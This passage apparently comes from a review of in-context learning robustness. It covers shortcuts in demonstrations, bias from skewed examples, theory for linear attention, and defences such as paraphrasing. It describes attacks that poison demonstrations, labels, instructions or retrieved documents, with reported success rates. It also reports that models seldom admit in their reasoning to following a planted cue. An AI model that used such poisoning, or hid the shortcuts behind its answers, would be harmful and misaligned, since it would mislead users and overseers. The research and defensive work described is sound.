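Other results in the same paper don't fit this pattern, because the larger model lost less. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 49.8 points and the 13-billion-parameter model's by 34.6. The team also placed triggers around names and dates that a model had to extract from a text. When the task was to find a film's director, a word trigger lowered the smaller model's score by 15.6 points and the larger one's by 6.6. For flight departure dates, the losses were 7.5 and 2.9 points. The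 paper nevertheless describes the size effect as holding for information extraction as well.

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the general claim and cites several other studies. It suggests that larger models are better at learning new relations between inputs and labels from a prompt, including unwanted ones. It also distinguishes between shortcuts that a model learns from the demonstrations and shortcuts it already had. GPT-3's errors on HANS probably come mainly from the second kind, because a few random MNLI pairs are unlikely to have taught it the overlap rule.

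*DecodingTrust* (2023) built demonstrations in which a grammatical pattern from HANS always appeared with the label "entailment", or always with "non-entailment". Some of these demonstrations, including ones based on passive sentences, lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than the more capable GPT-4. Larger models may well be better at detecting patterns in the prompt, while later training may make them better at distinguishing which patterns matter, but these studies did not vary size and later training separately.

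### Skewed answers on tests of social bias

A prompt can also contain a shortcut because its answers are too uniform. Si and colleagues showed this with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that the text does not say. The other half give enough information to identify the right person. GPT-3 received eight demonstrations with different mixtures of answers:

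| Demonstrations | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Balanced | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous questions, neutral answers | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous questions, stereotyped answers | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous questions, answers against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 |

A bias score of 0 means no preference for stereotyped answers, and 100 means the model always chooses the stereotyped answer when it names somebody. With only neutral demonstrations, GPT-3 looks perfectly unbiased, but it has mostly learned to decline to answer and gets just 13.2% of the clear questions right.

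In the last row, demonstrations against the stereotype gave almost the same stereotyped answers as demonstrations in favour of it. This counts against Si and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3 picks up the bias in its demonstrations. GPT-3 apparently learned from both kinds to name a person every time, so its preference for the stereotype must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

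The direction of the bias in the demonstrations did carry over to GPT-3's answers on WinoBias, which tests whom a pronoun such as "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about people's occupations. On sentences that require knowledge of the world, GPT-3 was 8.1 points more accurate for stereotypical pairings than for anti-stereotypical ones when the demonstrations were balanced. The gap grew to 51.0 points when all 16 demonstrations were stereotypical. When all 16 were anti-stereotypical, GPT-3 was instead 30.0 points more accurate for anti-stereotypical pairings. Those demonstrations also lowered its accuracy from above 95% to between 51% and 57% on sentences where the grammar alone gives the answer, so GPT-3 had learned a rule that overrode grammar it could otherwise follow.

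An instruction can counteract some of this. Si and colleagues added one to the BBQ prompt with stereotyped answers, asking the model to treat groups equally and choose "unknown" when information is lacking. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, and the bias score fell to 1.9. But accuracy on clear questions fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, below the 76.0% with balanced demonstrations. For anyone who can choose the demonstrations, balancing them works better than adding an instruction to a skewed set.

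### Training a model to ignore shortcuts in its examples

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to remove this weakness through training. They trained a small network with 80 million weights, mostly on images that another network had already converted into lists of numbers. In their main dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds. The background is the shortcut, since most water birds appear in front of water. The network received up to 512 labelled images and then one to classify.

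Ordinary training failed in two ways. The network stored the task in its weights and ignored the examples, doing no better with 512 than with 2. It also relied on the background. Two changes to the training data fixed both problems:

- The team shuffled the order of the numbers representing each image, using a new order for every training sequence. The network could no longer memorise which numbers indicate a water bird and had to infer it from the examples.
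- In the examples, 90% of birds had the usual background. Among the images that the network had to classify, bird and background were unrelated, so relying on the background no longer paid off.

The resulting network was compared with standard classifiers trained on the same labelled images, including one trained with GroupDRO, a method that minimises error on the group a classifier handles worst. On birds with the less favourable combination of type and background, the in-context network beat both ordinary training and GroupDRO at almost every number of examples. This comparison comes closest to the one missing from Tang and colleagues' work, though training a small classifier on image features is quite different from fine-tuning a language model.

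The network had learned to ignore one shortcut rather than shortcuts in general. When the team made the background signal much stronger, the network scored 100% on birds with the usual background and 0% on the others. A network trained on many artificial tasks with different shortcuts did well on Waterbirds without having seen it. But it too failed completely when the background signal was strong, while the standard classifiers still gave useful results with 32 or more examples. Training on a wide variety of tasks apparently protects against shortcuts similar in kind and strength to those seen in training.

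### Shortcuts in newer models

Tests of newer models often use a visible mark as the shortcut. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a prompt that contains several multiple-choice questions with a small black square beside each correct option. In the test question, the square is beside a wrong option.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) checked whether models that switched to the marked option mentioned the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 3% of the time. Models that write out long reasoning did so more often, but still in a minority of cases (17% for a Qwen model, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini). Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether it used a shortcut. A square is also more ambiguous than Tang and colleagues' neutral word. In one answer, Gemini inferred that the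 user wanted it to choose the marked option, which is a fair guess given such an odd prompt.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026) still found such effects in recent Gemma and Llama models, but they were hard to measure. Both models often answered all the demonstration questions again before reaching the test question, so a program that read only the first line would have scored the wrong answer. The estimated effect of the squares on the original Llama model ranged from 0.065 to 0.539, depending on whether the researchers counted lists without an answer to the test question as non-answers or left them out.

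## Attacks that alter the demonstrations or instructions

Misleading demonstrations can get into a prompt by accident, but somebody who wants a model to give wrong answers can also put them there. Such an attacker can reach different things in the two kinds of model:

| What the attacker changes | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | before training; the effect lasts until someone retrains the model | at any time before the query; the effect lasts until someone replaces the examples |
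| Instruction | usually has none | at any time before the query |
| Test input | after deployment | after deployment |

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that flipping training labels requires direct access to the training data, which a dishonest annotator might have. Demonstrations can be easier to reach because they may come from a shared dataset. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, consider an attacker who can alter part of such a dataset but doesn't know the test questions, the model or the number of demonstrations. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker controls the whole prompt, and users only send queries. Systems that look up documents before answering are similarly vulnerable to planted texts. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On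 the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tried 225 combinations of document collection, search method, query and target information, and found that such texts could compromise retrieval for medical questions.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that an attack on the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so defences against poisoned training data may miss it. The attack is easier to undo, though, because replacing eight demonstrations takes much less work than retraining a model.

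### Changing the demonstrations but not the question

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested attacks that alter only the text of the demonstrations, leaving the test item, the instruction and all the labels unchanged. The alterations were misspellings and word swaps, and an automatic similarity score limited how far each demonstration could move from its original meaning. Human annotators judged about 90% of the successful alterations coherent, grammatical and fluent.

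The team attacked GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. They measured the success rate, which is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under attack. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

| Task | Accuracy, 8 unaltered demonstrations | Success rate, 1 altered | 4 altered | 8 altered | 8 altered, reused on unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.2 | 41.9 | 44.0 | 56.4 | 41.0 |
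| Type of question (TREC) | 58.4 | 42.0 | 78.4 | 90.8 | 50.1 |
| Topic of an article (DBpedia) | 77.8 | 59.4 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 72.3 |
| Inference (RTE) | 61.8 | 77.6 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 9.7 |

In every column but the last, the alterations were tailored to each test item, so the attacker had to know the item and see the model's probabilities for each label. Demonstrations altered for one item often did little harm to others, and on RTE, reusing them raised accuracy slightly. The last column therefore gives results for a second version of the attack, which searched for alterations that worked on 15 items at once. It shows the relative loss of accuracy on other items.

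RTE is the easiest task to attack item by item but the hardest to attack with reused demonstrations. LLaMA-7B scored only 61.8% on it before any attack, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of its correct answers were probably so marginal that almost any change could reverse them, but a change that reverses one answer can correct another. The SST-2 result is more worrying because a fixed set of altered demonstrations lowered accuracy on unseen reviews from 93.7% to 55.3%, close to guessing.

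Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. Attack success rates rose with the number of demonstrations for all three models and all four tasks. But the limit on changes applied to each demonstration separately, so the attacker could alter about eight times as much text in a prompt with eight demonstrations as in a prompt with one. Altering only one of the eight would better test whether longer prompts are more fragile.

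### Wrong labels, reworded examples and altered instructions

An attacker can also change the labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight demonstrations the same label and tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on items that belonged to the other class. No model scored above 12% at telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

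These figures cover only one class. A model that always answers "cat" gets every cat item right, so its accuracy over both classes would be about 50%. The test sets were also small, and the models were not instruction-tuned. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, lost only 18 points when prompted in its normal chat format.

He et al. replaced up to five words in each demonstration with synonyms and kept the labels correct. They chose the synonyms to disturb the internal values of Llama-2-7B as much as possible. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. The same demonstrations lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5%, so the attack partly carries over to a model whose internals the attacker can't see. Llama-2-7B's score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because it often produced something other than the two permitted labels rather than misjudging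 the reviews.

He and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones, and write that this lowered accuracy by less than 7%. That is true of Llama-2-7B on SST-2, but the model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.6% on a dataset of emotions in tweets.

It is not clear whether rewording or relabelling does more damage. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, attacked Llama-2-7B in several ways on six classification datasets. It had eight demonstrations, which the team either drew at random or retrieved for their similarity to the test item. The table gives the average share of accuracy lost:

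| What the attacker changes | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Test input, by misspelling | 53.6% | 50.1% |
| Test input, by near-synonyms | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| Test input, by words that fit the context | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| Wording of the demonstrations | 24.1% | 31.3% |
| Labels of the demonstrations | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Half the examples, replaced with unrelated ones | 4.0% | 5.2% |

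Here wrong labels did far more harm than rewording, whereas He and colleagues found the reverse. One reason is that random labels are right half the time in a two-class task, while an attacker can choose labels that are all wrong. The two rewording attacks also had different aims and limits. Retrieval helped a little against altered test inputs but made altered demonstrations more harmful, which makes sense if a model gives more weight to examples that resemble the question.

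Wang and colleagues' attack was also much less effective in this study, succeeding on 14% of RTE items compared with 100% in the original experiment. The model was newer and scored 73% on RTE before the attack, so it may have chosen fewer of its answers by a narrow margin.

An attack can change many of a model's answers without lowering its accuracy. In *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a study of social media posts about health, altered demonstrations changed 67% of a model's answers, but its accuracy rose from 33% to 37%.

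In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark that misspells or rewords the instruction. On SST-2 with altered instructions, Llama-2-7B scored 70.7%, Llama-2-13B 77.4% and the larger Mixtral 80.2%. The paper doesn't give scores with the original instructions, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered performance.

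### Attacking both methods with the same model

Few if any studies attack a prompted and a fine-tuned version of the same language model by altering their examples under the same budget. It is unclear what would count as an equal budget, because one altered example is an eighth of the task data in a prompt with eight demonstrations but only a ten-thousandth of a fine-tuning set with 10,000 examples.

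It may be fairer to compare prompting and fine-tuning by altering the same share of a dataset that both draw on. He et al. did this for prompting alone, using five random demonstrations from SST-2. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell by over 7 points when 10% of the dataset was altered, by 15 points at 20%, and by about 70 points at 100%. The drop was roughly proportional to the share altered, as expected if each altered demonstration does about the same harm. To show which method is safer, the study would also have had to attack a model fine-tuned on the same data.

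Yu and colleagues come closest to a comparison on one model, but only for attacks on the test input. They attacked thousands of RTE training examples and kept 16,206 altered versions that had fooled the model. In one setup, they added these versions, with their correct labels, to the pool from which Llama-2-7B retrieves demonstrations. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on them and then prompted it as usual.

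| Llama-2-7B on RTE | Ordinary accuracy | Average share lost under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.5 | 74.1% | 18.5 |
| Altered examples in the retrieval pool | 72.2 | 58.5% | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning on altered examples | 77.2 | 60.5% | 30.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Yu and colleagues favour the retrieval pool because it has the lower success rate, but the fine-tuned model is slightly more accurate both before and under attack. The difference under attack is too small to matter much. The pool is more practical in that it needs no training, although building it requires attacking thousands of examples. Its benefit also depends on the search method. With another retriever, the model still lost 71.7% of its accuracy.

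This experiment doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning is safer than ordinary prompting, because the fine-tuned model was trained on altered text and still received demonstrations.

### Theory for simple regression tasks

Mathematical results are easier to obtain for small models that learn a linear rule from their prompt. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_i$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. A one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified version of the usual mechanism, learns to do something close to

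$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{T}\,\Gamma\, x_q,$$

where $M$ is the number of examples and $\Gamma$ is a matrix fixed in training. This is one step of gradient descent on the examples.

Changing a single label $y_j$ by $\Delta$ changes the prediction by $\Delta\, x_j^{T}\Gamma x_q / M$. Unless $x_j^{T}\Gamma x_q$ is zero, an attacker can produce any output by choosing $\Delta$. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can do this by replacing one example, choosing either its input or its label. The model is vulnerable because it can't discard outliers, a weakness it shares with ordinary least-squares regression. In experiments, larger GPT-2-type transformers were also vulnerable, but training on altered examples helped considerably, even against attacks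 that changed more examples than the training had.

With many examples, $\Delta$ may have to be very large. A classifier's labels come from a short list, so an attacker can't make one arbitrarily large. This may partly explain why small transformers cope well with random label errors in artificial classification tasks. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), they reached perfect accuracy with 20% of the labels in the prompt flipped. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), by contrast, random noise in 10 of 39 examples clearly made models worse at fitting numerical functions.

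Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about linear attention. Their adversary replaces the usual distribution of tasks with a different one, up to a distance $\rho$ away. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They bound the expected error $R_\rho$ for the worst replacement:

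$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

- $R_0$ is the expected error without an adversary.
- $d$ is the number of input features, and $m$ is the size of each attention head, which stands for the model's capacity.
- $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt.
- $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$.

The second term covers a shift in the average task, and the third covers a change in how much tasks vary. For a given tolerable increase in error, the safe distance grows with $\sqrt m$, so a model with heads four times as large could withstand twice the shift.

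The proof assumes one layer of linear attention, normally distributed inputs and tasks, and pretraining that has reached the best possible weights. Under these assumptions, the model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. Zhang and colleagues say this equivalence is the first thing to fail in real language models, which have many layers and nonlinear attention.

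Caution is also needed because the adversary in this theorem changes which tasks occur, but the examples in the prompt remain genuine examples of the new task. The bound therefore doesn't protect against someone who alters one demonstration, and it is compatible with the result of Anwar and colleagues. The formula for ridge regression also doesn't contain $m$, so a model that has reached this optimum makes the same predictions whatever the size of its heads. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from a separate assumption about how a model's sensitivity changes with head size. The team checked the derivation with Lean, a computer proof checker, so the doubt is about the assumptions, not the algebra.

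Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels in the prompts of 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. With four demonstrations, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated a slightly larger share than the 7-billion-parameter one (0.60 against 0.57).

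A model that scores below 70% with correct labels gets a value near zero, so the measure partly reflects ordinary accuracy. The values above 0.5 are odd, since the paper describes flipping at most half the labels. If those values are correct, the models were still accurate when most demonstrations had wrong labels, and must have relied mainly on pretraining.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, study examples that are correct but misleading. When a prompt repeated the true statement that Rafael Nadal is not good at basketball enough times, GPT-2 models answered that basketball was his best sport. The 12-layer model needed two repetitions, the 24-layer model eight and the 36-layer model eleven. For linear attention, the researchers prove that deeper models resist better because they can take many small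 steps towards a solution instead of a few large ones. The deeper GPT-2 models are also larger overall, so depth may not be the only reason for their resistance.

### Defences and what they cost

A defender could try to catch reworded demonstrations by filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. He et al. measured how improbable the text was but did not test a filter. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the average improbability score was 4.7 for clean examples, 5.2 after synonym replacement and 9.6 after the attack added meaningless text at the end. A filter could probably catch the added text, but one strict enough to catch the synonyms would also discard many clean examples.

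They did test paraphrasing, in which GPT-4 rewrites every demonstration before Llama-2-7B sees it. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy changed as follows:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | 72 |
| Synonyms replaced | 16 | 40 |
| Characters replaced | 22 | 50 |
| Meaningless text added | 15 | 65 |
| Random labels | 58 | 59 |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on clean data by less than a point on average, though by 5.5 points on SST-2. It removed most of the damage from added text but less than half of the damage from synonyms, because a paraphrase can keep the altered meaning. It did almost nothing about wrong labels, because rewriting an input doesn't change its label. It requires a call to a stronger model for each demonstration, though an operator with a fixed pool of demonstrations has to make those calls only once.

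A defence against altered instructions can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, so it evidently needs testing on each model. Yang and colleagues tried two defences that need extra calls to the model. In the first, the model inspects and cleans the text before answering, then checks its answer. This raised Mixtral's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.5% but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 77.4% to 58.3%. In the second, the model rewrites the text to resemble a set of examples, which raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy to 80.9% but lowered Mixtral's to 69.2%.

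Adding explanations to the demonstrations can help on difficult test items. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, report gains of over 6% on eight challenge sets, including HANS and PAWS, though the explanations make prompts longer. They did not test this method against altered demonstrations, and an attacker who can alter those could presumably alter the explanations too.

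An operator can also leave the demonstrations out. Three of the models that Liu tested scored between 90% and 100% without any, higher than with balanced ones on the dog-and-cat task. Hatanpää and colleagues found that a description of the target data could replace demonstrations without reducing accuracy. If a task does need demonstrations, a person can check the labels of a small fixed set by hand, but this is much harder when the system retrieves different ones for every query.

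## Whether robustness comes from pretraining or from the examples

Some models do about as well without demonstrations as with them, so it isn't obvious what demonstrations contribute when they do help. There are two main hypotheses:

- **Recognition.** The model learned the task in pretraining, and the demonstrations only indicate which task the user wants. It takes so little from the examples that it has little chance to overfit to them.
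- **Learning.** The model works out the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, and it does this in a way that generalises better than fine-tuning.

Either hypothesis could explain why a prompted model loses less accuracy on shifted data. But if the recognition hypothesis is right, the robustness comes from pretraining, and prompting should help only with tasks that pretraining covered.

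Four things follow from the recognition hypothesis:

- Zero-shot prompting should be about as robust as in-context learning.
- The source of the demonstrations should matter little, as long as they show the right task.
- Wrong labels should do little harm, since the model already has its own idea of which label fits which input.
- Prompting should fail when the task contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, for instance when "positive" has to mean a bad review.

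### Zero-shot prompts and the source of the demonstrations

Zero-shot results mostly fit the recognition hypothesis. In question answering, Awadalla and colleagues found zero-shot and in-context models well above the fine-tuned trend, and Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa did better on HANS before fine-tuning than after. Liu and colleagues, however, found no such advantage for zero-shot prompting in inference and sentiment. Zero-shot robustness also doesn't rule out learning, because a model can start out robust and still learn from its examples.

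The evidence is also mixed on whether it matters where the demonstrations come from. GPT-3 did equally well on MRQA whether its demonstrations came from the source or the target datasets, but Mistral-7B lost up to 10 points on natural language inference when its demonstrations came from another genre.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made a much more extreme change, replacing the inputs in the demonstrations with random sentences from unrelated text and giving them random labels. In three of four set-ups, scores were 3 to 16 points lower than with random labels on real task inputs. Because the labels were random in both cases, the real inputs must have helped. This is compatible with recognition, since film reviews in the prompt are a good clue that the task is about film reviews. The source of the demonstrations may matter little only while they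 still resemble the task.

### Choosing among possible tasks

The recognition hypothesis also has a mathematical version, which goes back to a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues. It treats pretraining text as a mixture of many tasks. Given demonstrations $D$, an ideal model answers a new input $x$ by averaging over the tasks $t$ that could have produced them:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t P(y \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid D), \qquad P(t \mid D) \propto P(t)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, t).$$

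$P(t)$ is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in pretraining. Each demonstration $(x_i, y_i)$ multiplies a task's weight by the probability of the label $y_i$ given $x_i$ under that task. For simplicity, the formula assumes the inputs are equally likely under every task.

In a toy case with invented numbers, a model considers only two tasks, one with ordinary sentiment labels and one with flipped labels. The prior odds are 9 to 1 for ordinary labels. Under either task, a label follows that task's rule with probability 0.8, so each flipped demonstration is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely under the flipped task as under the ordinary one.

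| Flipped demonstrations | Odds, flipped to ordinary | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Two demonstrations are enough to overturn the prior. If a label follows the rule with probability only 0.55, the ratio drops to 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22 and the model needs eleven, since $1.22^{10} \approx 7.4$ is still below 9 and $1.22^{11} \approx 9.1$ is just above it. In general, the number of demonstrations has to exceed

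$$\frac{\ln(\text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}.$$

The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the task. When the ratio is 4, raising those odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 increases the requirement from two demonstrations to four. But no number of demonstrations helps if the task's prior probability is exactly zero.

A model that follows flipped labels could still be choosing among tasks from pretraining, if pretraining gave some weight to tasks whose labels have reversed meanings. The recognition hypothesis therefore implies that demonstrations override the prior slowly, and that they fail completely only for a task to which pretraining gave no weight.

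A demonstration that fits both tasks equally well has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. The model can't tell whether the user wants capitals or largest cities, which matters if the next country is the United States. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. In the paper's experiment on naming a sport for each country, Qwen3-235B scored 20% with eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60% with eight that identified the intended rule.

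A few random MNLI pairs usually fit both real entailment and the word-overlap rule, so which rule the model applies to HANS depends mostly on its prior.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested whether the labels in the demonstrations matter. They used models with 774 million to 175 billion weights and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

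In a smaller experiment, Min and colleagues made every label in the demonstrations wrong. MetaICL, a small model trained to use demonstrations, kept at least 92% of the benefit that correct demonstrations gave it over zero-shot prompting. The larger GPT-J kept 97% on multiple choice. It lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than without demonstrations. They conclude that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels.

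This may not hold generally. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news when given random labels. Several models also did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly make them worse.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. They tested every number of demonstrations up to the models' input limit. They also measured the probability of the correct label, which can fall a long way before a model's answer changes. When the demonstrations had random labels, LLaMA-2-70B did worse on all nine tasks. On SST-2, its average log-likelihood was 0.51 lower, so the typical probability of the correct label was $e^{-0.51} \approx 60\%$ of what it was when the demonstrations were labeled correctly.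 On RTE, it was about 80%.

Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement: accuracy is a less sensitive measure than probability, larger models respond more to labels, and random labels do more damage as the prompt gets longer. They also say that Min and colleagues used only 16 demonstrations. Min and colleagues did vary the number and found losses of mostly 0.8 to 1.6 points, but only with MetaICL and GPT-J, so model size may be the better explanation.

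The toy case suggests why prompt length could matter for an ideal model. With only two possible tasks, random labels favour each about equally and leave the prior unchanged. But suppose we add a task in which every label is a coin flip, with prior odds of 100 to 1 for ordinary labels over coin flips. A pair of one correct and one flipped label has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the ordinary task and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under coin flips, so each pair favours coin flips by a factor of 1.56. Ordinary labels are still favoured by about 2.8 to 1 after eight such pairs (16 demonstrations), but coin flips are favoured after 11 pairs (22 demonstrations). Random labels can therefore have little apparent effect on a model in a short prompt but make its predictions uncertain in a longer one. Kossen and colleagues observed something close to this in their Falcon models, whose predictions became less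 certain when the labels were random.

Deliberately wrong labels can do much more harm. Yu and colleagues' label attack reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by about 89%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels have little effect on models' predictions.

### Flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows flipped demonstrations should fall below 50% accuracy. When they flipped every label, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so the model usually but not always followed the new labels.

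Smaller models mostly kept giving the ordinary labels, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override pretraining emerges with size. Size can't be the only factor, because the accuracy of the original GPT-3, which is very large, fell to about chance but not clearly below it. Text-davinci-002 was trained differently from the original GPT-3, and OpenAI has not published its size.

Other studies disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues found that even their smaller models changed their predictions in response to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. But Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that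 small models cannot flip their labels.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. Accuracy on the new labels can rise with more demonstrations even if the model never reverses its answers consistently. The label changes also differ in difficulty. For natural language inference, Krishna Kumar changed entailment to neutral, neutral to contradiction and contradiction to entailment, which is probably harder to work out than a swap of "positive" and "negative".

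Even large models may not override pretraining completely. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on flipped labels rose above chance, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels. This gap levelled off and remained at the maximum prompt length. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped when there were few demonstrations, but not when there were many.

This lasting gap doesn't fit the simple Bayesian account. In the toy case, the probability of a flipped answer approaches 0.8, the same as the probability of an ordinary answer under ordinary labels. The order of the demonstrations shouldn't matter either, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. But when Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, the models favoured whichever kind came last.

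Kossen and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Wei and colleagues. For large models, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because one team mainly measured accuracy and the other emphasised certainty. Text-davinci-002 also did not fully reverse its predictions.

Instruction tuning strengthened the pretraining prior in PaLM, a Google model. When every label in the demonstrations was flipped, the original models followed the flipped labels often enough that their accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions did not fall clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a way to undo this by training a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that it has to get their meaning from the demonstrations. Models trained this way followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones,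 even though their training included no flipped labels.

How strongly a model relies on its prior therefore depends on later training as well as pretraining. A strong prior helps when someone has tampered with the labels, but hurts when the user wants the model to follow an unusual rule.

### Labels without meaning and tasks the model has not seen

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", so a model can't guess from the names alone which one means a positive review. Large models lost little accuracy. On RTE, code-davinci-002 (the model that Si and colleagues prompted) scored over 80%, while two earlier models in the same family scored close to chance.

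This shows that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but not necessarily that they learn a new task. A model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones only has to learn which new name goes with which side. Two other experiments are harder to explain as renaming:

- **An arbitrary numerical rule.** Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 random whole numbers and a label for each list. The label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum exceeded a threshold. The largest model of the Codex family beat guessing by 19 points, though it did no better than a standard statistical classifier.
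- **Private messages.** Kossen and colleagues asked models which of two of the paper's authors had written a message. The messages were private, so no model could have learned the two writing styles in pretraining. All but one of the models beat guessing, and accuracy improved with size.

Demonstrations can therefore teach a model a new relation. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) found signs that recognition and learning are separate processes inside a network, so both hypotheses may be partly right. Kim copied internal values from one prompt's computation into another's. Copying at one place carried over the type of task in 100% of cases, and copying at another carried over the specific links between inputs and outputs in 62%.

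None of this shows that what a model learns from a prompt holds up on shifted data. Wei and colleagues ran one small test of that with film reviews from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. They used meaningless labels and took the demonstrations from one dataset and the test items from the other. The table lists four GPT-3 models, probably in increasing order of size.

| Demonstrations → test | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
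|---|---|---|---|---|
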